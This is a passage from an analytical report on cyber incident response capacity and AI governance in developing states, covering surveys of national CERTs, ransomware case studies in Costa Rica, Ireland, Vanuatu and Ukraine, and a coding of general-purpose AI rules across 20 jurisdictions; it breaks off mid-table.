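Frameworks are spreading. Between the two editions, the average number of topics that a country's frameworks covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. The centre notes that this is an increase of 88 per cent in the South and 35 per cent in the North. But the North added more topics, and its lead grew from 5.7 to 6.4.

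Binding law is much rarer in the South, where 78 per cent of the cases were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the North. Applying these shares to the average number of topics suggests that a typical southern country has binding rules on about one topic and a typical northern country on about six.

Africa had the lowest average, at 22, and 21 per cent of its 170 cases were legally enforceable. African countries had implemented 66 per cent of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability, the area with the widest coverage. These rates probably rest on a few dozen cases each, but the difference is large and easy to explain. A ministry can start a training course with a donor's money and count the participants, but to apply an ethics rule it needs someone who can examine an AI system and tell its owner to change it.

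Countries sometimes show activity on AI without a formal policy. On AI literacy, 71 countries had a framework but 106 showed some activity, so at least 35 were active without one. Some of that activity may come from outside government, and an index that counted only strategies would miss it.

Nigeria does better on this index than on cybersecurity. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* reports that it came first in Africa and 38th in the world, with recognition for its work on AI literacy and children's rights. Its score of 45.93 was slightly above Singapore's 45.21, although Singapore, unlike Nigeria, belongs to the international network of institutes that test advanced models. The index covers rights, inclusion and public services, so a high score is not evidence that a state can test a model.

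Readiness indices focus more on whether a government could use AI than on whether it could control the risks. Sub-Saharan Africa scores well below every other region on Oxford Insights' government readiness index. Albayaydh and Flechais cite OECD research that attributes part of the gap to infrastructure and data governance rather than to a lack of strategies.

A comparison of seven leading AI readiness indices found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 per cent between them. The cybersecurity indices that Calderaro and Craig used were much more closely correlated. A minister whose country scores badly on one AI index may therefore find another on which it scores well, and if a donor chooses recipients by score, its choice may depend largely on which index it uses.

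## What the staff of response teams report

National index scores come mostly from officials and reviewers, so they show little about how a CERT's own staff see their work. *Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries, Part 2*, by Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues, reports a survey of the teams themselves. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a group of governments, companies and others that give or receive cyber assistance, commissioned the survey under its 2021 research agenda, and the Canadian government paid for it.

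### Who answered

The researchers received 28 responses. They kept the 18 complete ones and merged three from Trinidad and Tobago's CERT into one, which left 16 national teams. Ten are in Africa, three in Asia, and three in Latin America and the Caribbean. The oldest team, Tunisia's, dates from 2004 and the newest, Togo's, from 2021.

The researchers followed up with interviews. Their report mentions three teams in one place and ten interviews in another, apparently because only three of the ten specialists thanked in the acknowledgements worked for surveyed teams (those of Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt and Togo). The other seven came from training bodies, security companies and similar organisations, which means that much of the report's advice comes from people who provide assistance.

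All of the 16 states except Togo had a national cybersecurity strategy. But only a few teams said their strategy mentioned a national CERT, although ITU tells governments in its guide to cover it. If a strategy leaves out the CERT, the team's head has little to cite when asking for a budget.

### Money, people and telephones

One team said it had enough resources to fulfil its responsibilities. Eleven said shortages lowered the quality of their service, and four said major shortages limited their ability to provide services. Staffing was the main problem. All but one team had too few staff or poorly qualified staff, and they had trouble hiring because they could not pay enough or because their country had few experts.

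Ten teams had less than $10,000 a year for developing skills. By comparison, ITU's model contract for founding a CERT budgets about $13,500 for training and its materials. Money is not the only obstacle. Nine of the 16 had never used Coursera and 13 had never used Udacity, though both websites offer many free or cheap courses. Teams also blamed a lack of competent trainers and heavy workloads, and even a free course takes an analyst away from incidents for days.

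Most teams had less than $50,000 a year for equipment and tools, and four of those had less than $10,000. They relied on open-source software, which needs skilled people to run it. For *The Study of the Operational Practices of National CSIRTs*, Mohd Kassim (2023) surveyed and interviewed staff of 13 national teams worldwide and found the same reliance on free tools. These teams had no systematic way of judging the quality of tools, and later focus groups described their checks as informal and ad hoc. Saving money on tools therefore increases the need for experienced analysts, whom these teams also lack.

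Four of the 16 had no reliable telephone and email for receiving incident reports, and two had no reliable internet. This matters more than any missing software, because victims who are cut off from the network, as many were during the Morris worm, need to be able to reach someone by telephone.

### Ratings and shortages that do not match

The same teams rated their provision of 21 services, from accepting reports to training the public, as "none", "basic", "intermediate" or "advanced". Of their 325 ratings, 252 were basic or intermediate, 62 were advanced and only 11 were none. Almost every team thus claims to offer almost every service a national CERT could offer, although 15 of the 16 lack the resources for their responsibilities.

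Monitoring and detection, the service that the hypothetical four-person CERT lacks, illustrates the problem because it requires equipment, permission to watch other organisations' networks, and staff who look at the results every day. A monitoring team collects records from sensors and computers and uses software rules to pick out suspicious events. Its analysts then discard false alarms and pass the rest to the people who handle incidents.

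| Service | None | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | No answer | Plan it as a new service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detection | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Acquiring data on threats | 0 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Coordinating incident response | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Twelve of the 13 teams that answered the question said they already monitored networks, but six teams called monitoring a new service when asked about the next five years. Only the team that answered "none" and the three that skipped the question could have lacked it, so at least two teams planned to start a service they had said they already provided. The conflict is greater for acquiring data on threats, which all 16 teams said they already did and seven planned to start.

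The published results do not define "basic", so the staff may all have answered honestly. For example, a team might receive a free list of infected machines from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet, and forward it to telephone companies. Its staff could fairly call this basic monitoring, and if they also hoped to put sensors on the ministries' networks, they could fairly call that new.

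A team's rating of its service and its report of shortages can also both be true, because they measure different things. An analyst may handle each case competently, and rate the service as intermediate, while half the cases wait because the team has too few staff. The teams also had the same mixed incentives as the head of Jamaica's CERT, particularly since they were answering a survey for a forum that includes donors.

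The plans are even weaker evidence than the ratings. All 16 teams said they would start or expand each of the 21 services within five years, perhaps because the question allowed no other answer. The interviewed experts advised offering two or three services and doing them really well.

The survey's most credible answers are the specific ones, because an outsider could check whether a telephone works or how large a training budget is, but could hardly check a self-rating of "intermediate". Peer review would make such ratings easier to check. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a method for outside reviewers to check a team's score on the SIM3 model, and it expects a new team to need five years to reach the advanced stage, as Hountomey and colleagues note in the first part of their study.

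### How far 16 teams can stand for the rest

In *Mitigating Global Cyber Risk Through Bridging the National Incident Response Capacity Gap*, Dubois and Tatar planned to survey a representative sample, but the final sample consisted of the teams that chose to answer and finished the questionnaire. Understaffed teams are less likely to finish, and states without a CERT could not take part, so conditions are probably worse among those left out. On the other hand, teams that hoped for help had more reason to reply.

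The sample is also small. Four of the 16 teams lacked reliable telephone and email, but even if the 16 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 52 per cent. The finding on resources is more certain, since 15 out of 16 implies a share of at least 70 per cent on the same assumption.

The World Bank at the time classed only two of the 16 states surveyed, Malawi and Togo, as low-income. Dubois and Tatar used a much wider definition, an annual income of $875 to $10,725 per person, and gave Trinidad and Tobago as an example. But the survey's table lists that country's GDP per head as $26,176, about 25 times Malawi's. The definition and the table may use different measures of income, but neither Trinidad and Tobago nor Uruguay was still on the OECD's list of aid recipients.

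The study does not break down the answers by country, so the one team with enough resources could have been in Uruguay or in Benin. If teams in the richer states were better equipped, those in the poorer states were worse off than the totals suggest. Still, at least one of the teams in Uruguay and Trinidad and Tobago must have reported shortages, so a higher income does not by itself give a state a well-resourced CERT.

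Self-reports can be doubtful even on simple facts. Malawi's team gave 2018 as its launch year, but ITU's project to establish a CERT there began in late 2019 and took almost four years. The person who answered may have been counting from a decree or an earlier unit. Either way, the survey probably includes a team that ITU was still building.

### Checks from outside and newer surveys

*Africa lacks computer emergency response team readiness* (van Zyl, 2014) describes a cruder check by an outsider. At a conference in Johannesburg in May 2014, Charl van der Walt of the security company SensePost looked up the four African CERTs on an international list and found that only Mauritius's had an active website. South Africa's site was offline and Kenya's was "temporarily unavailable".

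Tunisia's site displayed a message that it had detected and blocked an attack, which suggests that a security filter had turned the visitor away. Someone was evidently protecting the site, so it is a poor example of a missing CERT. The list may also have been out of date, and a team can answer the telephone while its website is down. Still, a victim looking for help that day would have struggled to find it in at least two of the four countries, and van der Walt's check did not rely on the teams' assessments of themselves.

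No one seems to have repeated the survey of the 16 teams. More recently, *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, drew on interviews and written answers gathered from 12 national teams between June and August 2025. The teams came from rich states such as Canada and Japan as well as from Argentina, South Africa and Sri Lanka. The paper describes unequal technical expertise and staffing, and weak mandates that leave a national CERT dependent on what others volunteer.

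Its main finding, though, is a lack of trust. Organisations withhold information because they fear for their reputation, compete with the CERT for money, or dislike its ties to the defence ministry. Trust between countries often depends on individuals who know each other, and it is lost when they change jobs. Dominioni and Hinkel do not report how many teams had each problem, but they describe the lack of trust as worldwide, which suggests that a bigger budget would not fix it.

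The largest recent survey, in INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), covers mainly the police and draws on answers from 36 of 49 African member states in 2025. Of these 36, 94 per cent said they had too few tools for digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers and telephones, and 78 per cent cited inadequate budgets and too few specialists. Only 17 per cent had a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people, and many units had fewer than 10. INTERPOL checked the answers against security companies' data on attacks to remove bias, but such data cannot show whether a police unit has enough staff.

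Police also reported how well they worked with CERTs. Cooperation was strong in East Africa, moderate in West Africa, mixed in southern Africa and weak in Central Africa. The East African result is less reliable because only 56 per cent of states there responded, compared with 94 per cent in West Africa.

A Namibian report on the country's cybersecurity in 2025 calls for the national CERT to improve its monitoring, detection and coordination, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Namibia reports 37% surge in cyberattacks in 2025*.

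Funders report more progress. The World Bank (2025) reports that Ghana's cybersecurity staff grew from three civil servants to more than 100, and that Bangladesh's CERT, one of the 16 in the earlier survey, resolves 70 per cent of reported incidents within two hours. Ghana's growth is a large gain, because staff are what teams say they lack most. Bangladesh's figure is harder to interpret, because it would also rise if the team received more simple reports, and it leaves out attacks that nobody reported.

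### Finding staff and keeping them

Togo, the only surveyed state without a strategy, has the most unusual way of funding its response team. The company Cyber Defense Africa runs the national CERT for the government's cybersecurity agency. It charges operators in critical sectors for membership and extra services, sells training to companies, and uses its freedom as a private employer to offer staff incentives to stay. Hountomey and colleagues call the team fully sustainable, but that is a bold judgement about a CERT founded in 2021, and one of their interviewees worked there. A team that depends on fees also has a reason to help a bank before a village clinic. Still, Togo shows that a state can find a way to pay its analysts before it writes a strategy.

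Other teams try to train more people than they lose. Turkey's CERT has run summer camps with universities and companies since 2011, including a track on strategy for social science students. Its experts also taught on new graduate programmes at two universities and gradually withdrew as the universities became able to run the programmes themselves. Egypt's CERT helped a professional institute develop a cybersecurity track, taught courses and supervised graduation projects, which gave it a steady supply of recruits. Both CERTs had experts to spare for teaching, which is hard for the other teams to manage. Seven of the 16 surveyed teams had little or no contact with universities.

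Some practices cost much less. Teams write down their procedures in internal wikis so that an analyst who leaves does not take all the knowledge with them. The expert who led the development of Tunisia's CERT recommended approaching organisations before they report anything, for example by telling a bank about a threat to its network. This could help in a country such as Jamaica, where few victims report attacks.

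Stronger teams also teach weaker ones. Egyptian staff have trained the CERTs of Tanzania and Uganda, and some teams send analysts to intern at another country's CERT. In the Pacific, APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the region, has paired new national teams with established ones. According to Cybil Portal's *CERT NZ Pacific Partnership Programme*, New Zealand's CERT employed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff from December 2019 to June 2025 to help Pacific teams, partly through mentoring and secondments.

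Pacific agencies still want more help training staff. Their network, the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network (PaCSON), launched its *Capacity Building Action Plan 2025-2028* in October 2025, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Pacific Partnerships*. In the plan, PaCSON reports a shrinking skilled workforce and asks for yearly secondments, courses that teach staff to train others, and university partnerships. One of its measures of success is the number of courses that Pacific members teach locally, which is a better sign of lasting capacity than the number they attend.

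### Sharing a team between states

A small state could also share its CERT with its neighbours. A team of four is too small to staff one post around the clock, but if five states each lent two analysts, the ten could staff two. The case for sharing looks strongest in Oceania, where 43 per cent of states have a national CERT, the lowest share of any region in Dominioni and Hinkel's count.

Pacific governments have tried sharing a regional response team, PacCERT, which started work in 2011 but suspended operations in December 2014 and never resumed. Tonga, Papua New Guinea and Samoa then founded their own CERTs. For *Cybersecurity Maturity in the Pacific Islands*, Adams, Oliver and Rudolph interviewed four practitioners about what a new regional arrangement should look like. One had set up and run Tonga's CERT, one worked on policy for Kiribati's government, and two were European advisers.

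The interviewees complained that donors offered generic workshops without measuring the results and treated very different countries alike. Skilled staff left for better jobs in Australia, New Zealand and the United States. The interviewees also said that the region had no legal framework to protect sensitive information shared between states. Without one, a government has good reason to keep foreign analysts off its networks, even if they are more skilled than its own.

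Adams and colleagues therefore propose a network instead of a single team. Each state would keep an independent CERT that concentrates on a few services, and a central body would coordinate training and information. This respects sovereignty but gives up much of the saving, because every state still needs its own staff. Specialisation also requires a state to rely on its neighbour's analysts in an emergency, and Dominioni and Hinkel found trust between national teams lacking. Adams and colleagues interviewed only four people, one of them the founder of a national CERT, so their study is weak evidence on whether governments would accept a single regional team on better terms.

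PaCSON's plan goes a little further towards pooling. It proposes a regional security operations centre with a "break-glass" response function, which members would call on only in an emergency. AfricaCERT, a forum of response teams, can already act as a similar last resort in Africa when an attack hits a network that no other team covers.

The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States hired NRD Cyber Security to draw up a common framework for national CERTs in Grenada, Dominica, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, according to Cybil Portal's *Supporting the OECS in the establishment of CIRTs in the East Caribbean*. The project ended in February 2025. According to a status report that month on the World Bank's *Caribbean Digital Transformation Project* (2025), the organisation develops the regional models and the countries carry them out.

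Sharing the design saves consultants' fees, but each country still has to find its own analysts. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has about 100,000 people. *CARDTP makes regional push with OECS to tackle cyber threats* (The Voice, 2026) reports that in April 2026 one of the country's ministers described two separate teams, one to protect government systems and one to coordinate the response across all sectors.

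## Cyberattacks as a test of capacity

A response team can rate its own service as "intermediate" for years without anyone checking. A large attack tests capacity more publicly, because people notice when a hospital loses its records or a customs office stops clearing goods. Four incidents between 2021 and 2024 left enough evidence to examine who detected the intruders and how quickly, who did the technical work, and whether the bodies responsible under the national strategy did their jobs.

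### Costa Rica before April 2022

Costa Rica, which was on the OECD's list of aid recipients in 2022, had the standard institutions. The government founded a national CERT by decree in March 2012 and published a cybersecurity strategy for 2017 to 2021, with eight lines of work that included national coordination, critical infrastructure and risk management. The country rose 39 places in ITU's index between 2018 and 2020, to 76th, according to *Estrategia Nacional de Ciberseguridad de Costa Rica*, a draft of the next strategy by the science and technology ministry (MICITT).

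The CERT, which belongs to the same ministry, had three posts, one of them vacant, according to *Informe Final de Gestión* (Brenes Ramírez, 2023), a handover report by the ministry's outgoing director of digital governance. The CERT's head had a second role and held a post that belonged to the telecommunications side of the ministry. Mario Robles, whose security company helped the government respond to the attack, said in an interview for The World's *Son of Conti* (2022) that fewer than five people handled cybersecurity controls for more than 300 public institutions. The hypothetical CERT with four staff is therefore close to what a middle-income state with a rising score had.

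In 2021 the comptroller, Costa Rica's public auditor, found that 62 per cent of institutions had no dedicated cybersecurity staff, according to *Ley de Ciberseguridad de Costa Rica*, a bill by a group of legislators (Hernandez Rojas, 2022). The bill also cites audits that found serious weaknesses in the finance ministry in 2019 and in the national digital health record in early 2022. The attacks did the most damage to those two systems.

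The rules were weak too. Costa Rica had no current strategy when the attack came, because the previous one had ended in December 2021 and the draft of its successor was still incomplete the following August. MICITT's *Directriz N° 133* (2022) ordered central government to follow the CERT's technical measures but only urged decentralised bodies to do so. Those bodies include the Costa Rican Social Security Fund, which runs the public hospitals and clinics. The government issued the directive on 1 April 2022 (MICITT 2023), about two weeks before the attack.

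### The attacks on Costa Rica

Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, got into the network of Costa Rica's finance ministry on 11 April 2022 with stolen credentials for its remote-access system, according to AdvIntel, an American company that monitors criminal groups. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reports that AdvIntel learned of the intrusion on 14 April. The ministry announced it publicly four days later, on the evening of 18 April, after its systems had begun to fail. There is no sign that the CERT detected the intrusion.

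The CERT then had trouble finding out how bad the attack was. Jorge Mora, then the science ministry's director, told The World that the finance ministry said it had the attack under control when it clearly did not. The CERT had to rely on what the victim chose to report, and it shared a network with the science ministry, which was also attacked, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*.

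The attackers targeted 27 public bodies. Tax and customs systems stopped, and the education ministry struggled to pay 13,000 staff. Conti demanded $10 million and later doubled the figure. The government refused to pay, and the gang published more than 670 gigabytes of stolen data. On 8 May the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency, the first by any country over a cyberattack.

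On 31 May, six weeks after the first attack, a second gang, Hive, attacked the Social Security Fund. Staff still seem to have found out when many of the printers began producing copies of the ransom note. The ransomware reached at least 30 of about 1,500 servers, and the fund shut down its systems, including the digital patient record. Clinics went back to paper, and some small rural ones closed.

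The finance ministry took two months to restore its tax and customs platforms, and the health systems were still offline almost a month after the second attack, according to Q Costa Rica. Estimates of the losses vary widely, from importers and exporters' figure of $125 million in the first 48 hours to roughly $30 million a day in AS/COA's *LatAm in Focus*. The comptroller, whose count is more reliable, found that the attacks disrupted the work of at least 45,535 officials and 49 types of public service.

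Much of the help in restoring services came from the United States, Spain and Israel. American help included technical assistance through an information-sharing programme, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *Costa Rica under assault is a troubling test case on ransomware attacks*. The government installed MicroClaudia, Spanish software that blocks ransomware, receiving 20,000 copies free and paying for another 100,000. Local companies such as Robles's also helped. The CERT worked directly on rebuilding the finance ministry's systems but did not have the staff to do much more.

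Institutions only partly followed the roles set out in the strategy. The science ministry and its CERT coordinated the first weeks, as planned, but the emergency decree then gave command to the presidency. A reform on 28 July brought the ministry and the national emergency commission back in. The comptroller also found that the CERT had never produced an incident reporting form, so institutions under attack did not know what to report. A CERT can write such a form in an afternoon, so its absence after ten years suggests that nobody had rehearsed a serious incident.

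### What Costa Rica changed afterwards

In response to the emergency, the government hired nine people for the CERT, more than it had added in the previous decade. The team grew to 12 and could work around the clock. By March 2023 it had checked more than 200 institutions for vulnerabilities and handled about 734,000 automatic alerts at 167 of them. The alerts show that the CERT could finally monitor other institutions' networks, but not how many attacks it stopped.

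Brenes Ramírez also describes how fragile the gains were. The nine new staff had six-month contracts, renewable once. The CERT's head resigned in July 2022, in the middle of the response, and the ministry could not refill the post because the position belonged to telecommunications. The ministry found 15 million colones, about $22,000, to hire contractors instead. The emergency commission approved its general plan on 21 July, three months after the attack, and the spending plans on 6 October. Other institutions complained that the commission was absent and its procedures unclear.

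Training was also spread unevenly. Of 7,219 people enrolled in a basic cybersecurity course, 4,374 worked for one bank and 2,649 for the finance ministry. The Social Security Fund, which has around 50,000 employees, enrolled 32. In May 2023, a year after the attacks, the Contraloría General de la República's audit *Informe de auditoría de carácter especial sobre la seguridad de la información* (2023) found that the health ministry still had no cybersecurity risk management.

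The CERT became part of a cybersecurity directorate, which MICITT (2023) lists as also containing a security operations centre, with a service that runs 24 hours a day. The United States announced $25 million in cybersecurity aid in March 2023. The legislators' bill would go further by creating an agency with power to require reports from operators of critical systems and to punish those that ignored it.

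Hernandez Rojas argues in the bill that the measures behind Costa Rica's better ranking never became effective protection. That is close to a definition of isomorphic mimicry, although legislators promoting a new agency have a reason to criticize the old arrangements. The CERT's three posts and missing form support the argument. The outage is much weaker evidence, because a rich state hit by the same attacker did not clearly do better.

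### Ireland's health service

Conti attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the public hospitals, in May 2021. Ireland had a national cybersecurity strategy for 2019 to 2024 and a National Cyber Security Centre that included its CERT. The centre had about 25 staff and no permanent director. The health service had around 15 people in cybersecurity roles for more than 70,000 devices, and no senior executive solely responsible for cybersecurity.

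The consultancy PwC later reconstructed the attack for the health service. On 18 March an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet that had arrived by email. The attackers then spent eight weeks moving through the network. Antivirus software detected them more than once, but nobody opened an investigation. On 13 May the antivirus supplier wrote that threats on at least 16 systems needed attention, and the security team responded by asking colleagues to restart the servers. Early the next morning the attackers ran the ransomware, hospitals reported that their files were locked, and the health service switched off its entire network.

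Recovery took months even though the attackers gave the health service a decryption key for free on 20 May. A private incident response company, the national centre and the armed forces helped. By 21 September the health service had decrypted all its servers and restored 99 per cent of its applications. The outage lasted longer than the one at Costa Rica's finance ministry, though the two are hard to compare because a hospital network has far more separate systems than a tax office.

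The attackers spent eight weeks inside the Irish network and only one inside the Costa Rican one. In both cases they chose when the victim would find out, so the shorter stay does not mean that Costa Rica was quicker to find them.

Ireland's case shows that a state's failure to stop a cyberattack is not enough to conclude that it copied its institutions from other states. Ireland had money, universities and a strategy that its own officials wrote for its own reasons, yet it missed an intruder for two months. Parts of the Irish system still worked. The same gang also entered the Department of Health, which stopped the ransomware with help from the national centre. Within weeks, the government decided to expand the centre to 45 staff in 18 months and 70 in five years, in permanent posts, whereas Costa Rica's government hired its nine staff for a year at most.

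### Vanuatu's government network

Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people, founded its CERT in 2018 and had a cybersecurity strategy that ran to 2030. In early November 2022, as a new government was taking office, an attack disabled the state's email, websites and shared databases.

Officials used private email accounts, paper and their own telephones for weeks. Australia sent specialists to help rebuild the network. About a month after the attack, the government said it had restored roughly 70 per cent of the network. It disclosed little about the attackers or how long they had been inside, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CERT noticed anything before the systems failed.

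One government office ran the network and housed the CERT. That is a sensible way for a state this size to use a few technicians, but it left the office repairing its own systems when everyone else needed it to coordinate. The written procedures that the UK government had praised do not solve that problem, but a second group of technicians would, and Vanuatu got one by calling Australia. If a small state's realistic plan is to know whom to call, its CERT did a useful part of its job, even though it could not do the technical work alone.

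### Ukraine's power and water suppliers

Ukraine, which is on the OECD's list, has had a national CERT since 2007. In March 2024 the CERT found that Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, had prepared to sabotage nearly 20 energy, water and heating companies in ten regions. Between 7 and 15 March it warned the companies, removed the malicious software, worked out how the intruders had got in, and helped to reconfigure servers and network equipment. In at least three cases the intruders had got in through one of the company's suppliers, using either the supplier's software or its staff's legitimate access for maintenance. The CERT believed that the attackers meant to increase the effect of missile strikes that spring.

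The CERT did the job of a national CERT when it found an intrusion that the victims had not reported, connected cases at different companies, and acted before the damage. The evidence is weakened because it comes from the CERT itself, which had good reason in wartime to publicise a success, and because nobody can observe sabotage that did not happen. The account is more credible because the CERT published technical details of the malware, which security companies could compare with their own data.

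Even so, Ukraine's record is mixed. In December 2023 attackers who had been inside the systems of the telephone company Kyivstar for months cut off service to about 24 million customers. A year later an attack took the justice ministry's registers offline for weeks. Ukraine also has many engineers, help from foreign governments and security companies, and more practice than any other state, so its CERT's record is weak evidence of what a team of four could do.

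### The four cases compared

| | Costa Rica, 2022 | Ireland, 2021 | Vanuatu, 2022 | Ukraine, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detected it | The finance ministry, once systems failed; a private company abroad knew earlier | Hospitals, once files were locked; earlier antivirus warnings led nowhere | Apparently the government, once systems failed | The national CERT |
| How fast | About a week after entry | Eight weeks after entry | Not disclosed | Before the sabotage; time since entry unclear |
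| Who did the technical work | Ministry staff, the CERT, local companies, the US, Spain and Israel | Health service staff, a private company, the national centre, the armed forces | Government technicians and Australian specialists | The CERT with the companies' staff |
| How long services were down | Two months for tax and customs; at least several weeks for health | About four months for full recovery | Over a month for full recovery | No reported outage |
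| Whether assigned roles operated | In part; the presidency then took command | Yes after the attack, but nobody acted on the warnings before it | Yes, with one office doing two jobs | Yes |

Costa Rica and Ireland responded to the attacks more similarly than their incomes would suggest. The clearest difference is that Ireland could hire a company and call on its army for extra help, while Costa Rica, like Vanuatu, relied on other governments. This help depends on friendly relations, and it may be slower or smaller when several states need it at once.

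### What incidents cannot show

Famous attacks are a biased sample because successful defenses rarely become public. Suppose one CERT faces 20 serious attacks and stops 19, while another faces a single attack and fails to stop it. Each appears in the news once, as a failure. Most teams cannot correct this impression, because a bank that has just escaped an attack does not want its CERT to announce it.

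Attackers also choose their targets, so an attack is poor evidence that a state was unusually weak. On the day the finance ministry disclosed the intrusion, a user linked to Conti was offering $500 or more on a criminal forum for access to similar Costa Rican networks. AdvIntel argues that the gang was less interested in the ransom than in publicity while its leaders moved to other groups. Robles suspected that Costa Rica's close ties to the United States had made it a target, and Chaves pointed to his own criticism of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ransomware groups also targeted stronger states. In the 90 days before the second attack, they tried to extort 15 government agencies in Brazil, nine in Argentina and three in Chile, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Brazil's count is higher because it has more agencies to attack.

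The length of an outage is also partly luck, since it depends on which systems the attackers reached, whether the backups survived, and whether the gang gave away the decryption key, as in Ireland. Detection time is a better test of a CERT because it depends more on the defenders, but a state that has not investigated an attack may not know when it began. Vanuatu's blank in the table may reflect secrecy or a lack of forensic skill.

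### Whether crises build capacity

An attack can give a minister the money and political attention that a strategy does not. Ukraine adopted its first cybersecurity strategy in March 2016, three months after hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people. It passed a cybersecurity law in 2017, after another attack on the grid and the destructive NotPetya malware. Costa Rica's CERT quadrupled in size within a year after staying tiny for ten. Past attacks hardly predicted which states adopted strategies, but they could still affect institutions that already exist.

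Pritchett and colleagues' idea of premature load bearing suggests instead that a crisis can weaken a new institution by demanding too much of it too soon. Costa Rica's CERT lost its director during the national emergency. Much of the new money also went to repairs. The response cost an estimated 15,949 million colones, about $24 million, roughly a thousand times what the ministry found to hire contractors for the CERT that summer. Even a small part of that sum, spent earlier, would have paid for several analysts for years.

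Jamaica's CERT opened its operations centre about six years after the CERT launched, without a comparable national emergency. Costa Rica's CERT took more than ten years to reach a similar point, and most of the change came in the last year. Two cases are too few to show which route is better, and states that suffered an attack and then changed nothing are less likely to be studied.

Planned reform also gave the crisis response something to build on. Costa Rica already had a CERT that could take on nine new staff, and the OAS, the EU and South Korea had worked with the ministry for years and knew whom to contact. Even if the 2012 decree had mostly created capacity on paper, it proved useful once money arrived. This supports the theory that form can come before function, though in this case ten years and an emergency came in between.

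The emergency measures were temporary, so the comptroller ordered the ministry to plan by July 2023 how the CERT would handle incidents as ordinary work once the emergency ended. A later attack provides a partial test of the country's capacity. In November 2024 ransomware struck RECOPE, the state company that imports Costa Rica's fuel. Staff kept fuel moving by processing sales by hand, a better result than the earlier clinic closures, but RECOPE still called in specialists from the United States to help restore its systems.

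## What AI laws and bills in adopting states require

After the 2022 cyberattacks, Costa Rican legislators wanted a cybersecurity agency that could issue binding orders as well as advice. Governments writing AI rules must also decide whether to make them binding, and most have so far chosen only to advise.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) records what 20 jurisdictions require for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for other systems. The 20 are the EU and 19 others, none of them home to a company that trains the most advanced models. Six are on the OECD's list of developing states: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Chile is no longer on the list, and the rest are rich. Having both groups in one sample lets us check whether only poorer states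 have weak rules.

### How the researchers found and coded the rules

Five researchers searched from 8 June to 30 July 2026 and left out anything published later. They started from OECD and UNESCO inventories of AI policy, then went through official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms everywhere. They did not rely on news reports or summaries for any rule.

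A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained rules on a risk specific to such models. It always qualified if it had rules on AI that people cannot control or shut down, or on AI that helps someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A law on AI in general did not qualify by itself.

From each document the researchers extracted every section on one of four subjects:

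- assessing risks serious enough to disrupt a whole sector
- testing models, or checking claims about them
- banning uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

They call each such section a provision, and for each one they recorded who has the duty, how firm the wording is, and whether the document is binding law. An AI model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each entry against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

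The data set contains 382 provisions from 101 documents, plus 205 entries recording that a provision is absent. Most trackers leave out absences, so readers cannot tell whether a state has no rule or nobody has searched for one.

The four subjects come largely from the EU, the OECD and the G7, so the EU's own law was likely to fit them best. The number of provisions measures how many sections a government has written on a subject, not how strict they are. The researchers coded only texts, so their data cannot show whether anyone obeys the laws.

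### Shared subjects and little binding law

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, and Kenya, like the EU, has some on all four. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those, Brazil has 18, and the other 18 jurisdictions share 41. Schwab and colleagues summarise this as convergence on form and divergence on force. They count ten jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own but name only nine: France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

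Binding documents are less precise about what they cover. Five of the 20 define general-purpose AI, compared with 37 of the 81 non-binding ones.

The binding share falls to about 4 per cent for provisions on testing, or six of 136. Four of the six require someone to carry out a test or check. Two of those four, in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's framework act on AI, apply to the company that built the model (the paper's abstract mentions only the EU). The third requires the European Commission to check certain systems before they go on sale, and the fourth requires audits of the impact assessments that Brazil's courts make of their own AI. None of the six developing states can therefore make a developer test its model.

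The other 130 provisions on testing are guidance, strategies or bills, and many would require little even if they were law. Organisations assess themselves under 90 of the 136, and most provisions name a type of test without defining what counts as passing it.

Reporting rules have similar gaps. A duty to report incidents is enforceable only if organisations know whom to tell, what triggers a report, how long they have and what happens if they fail to report. Of the 27 provisions on reporting, only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are European, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report harm from generative AI within 72 hours.

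India added AI to the reporting rules of its national CERT, an institution from the earlier wave. Organisations already had to report certain attacks to the CERT within six hours, and its guidelines now include attacks that exploit AI. This avoids founding a new office, but it works only where the CERT can handle the reports. In Hountomey and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 16 national teams lacked the resources for the work they already had.

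### Bills and laws by state

The table covers the six developing states in the sample, Chile, and two developing states outside it that have passed general AI laws.

| State | Binding rules on general-purpose AI | General AI law or bill | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 18 provisions in criminal, judicial and electoral rules | Bill that the Senate has passed | Before the lower house, October 2026 |
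| Chile | None | Bill from 2024 | Before the Senate while the government rewrites it, November 2026 |
| India | One set of rules for online platforms | None; voluntary guidelines | July 2026 |
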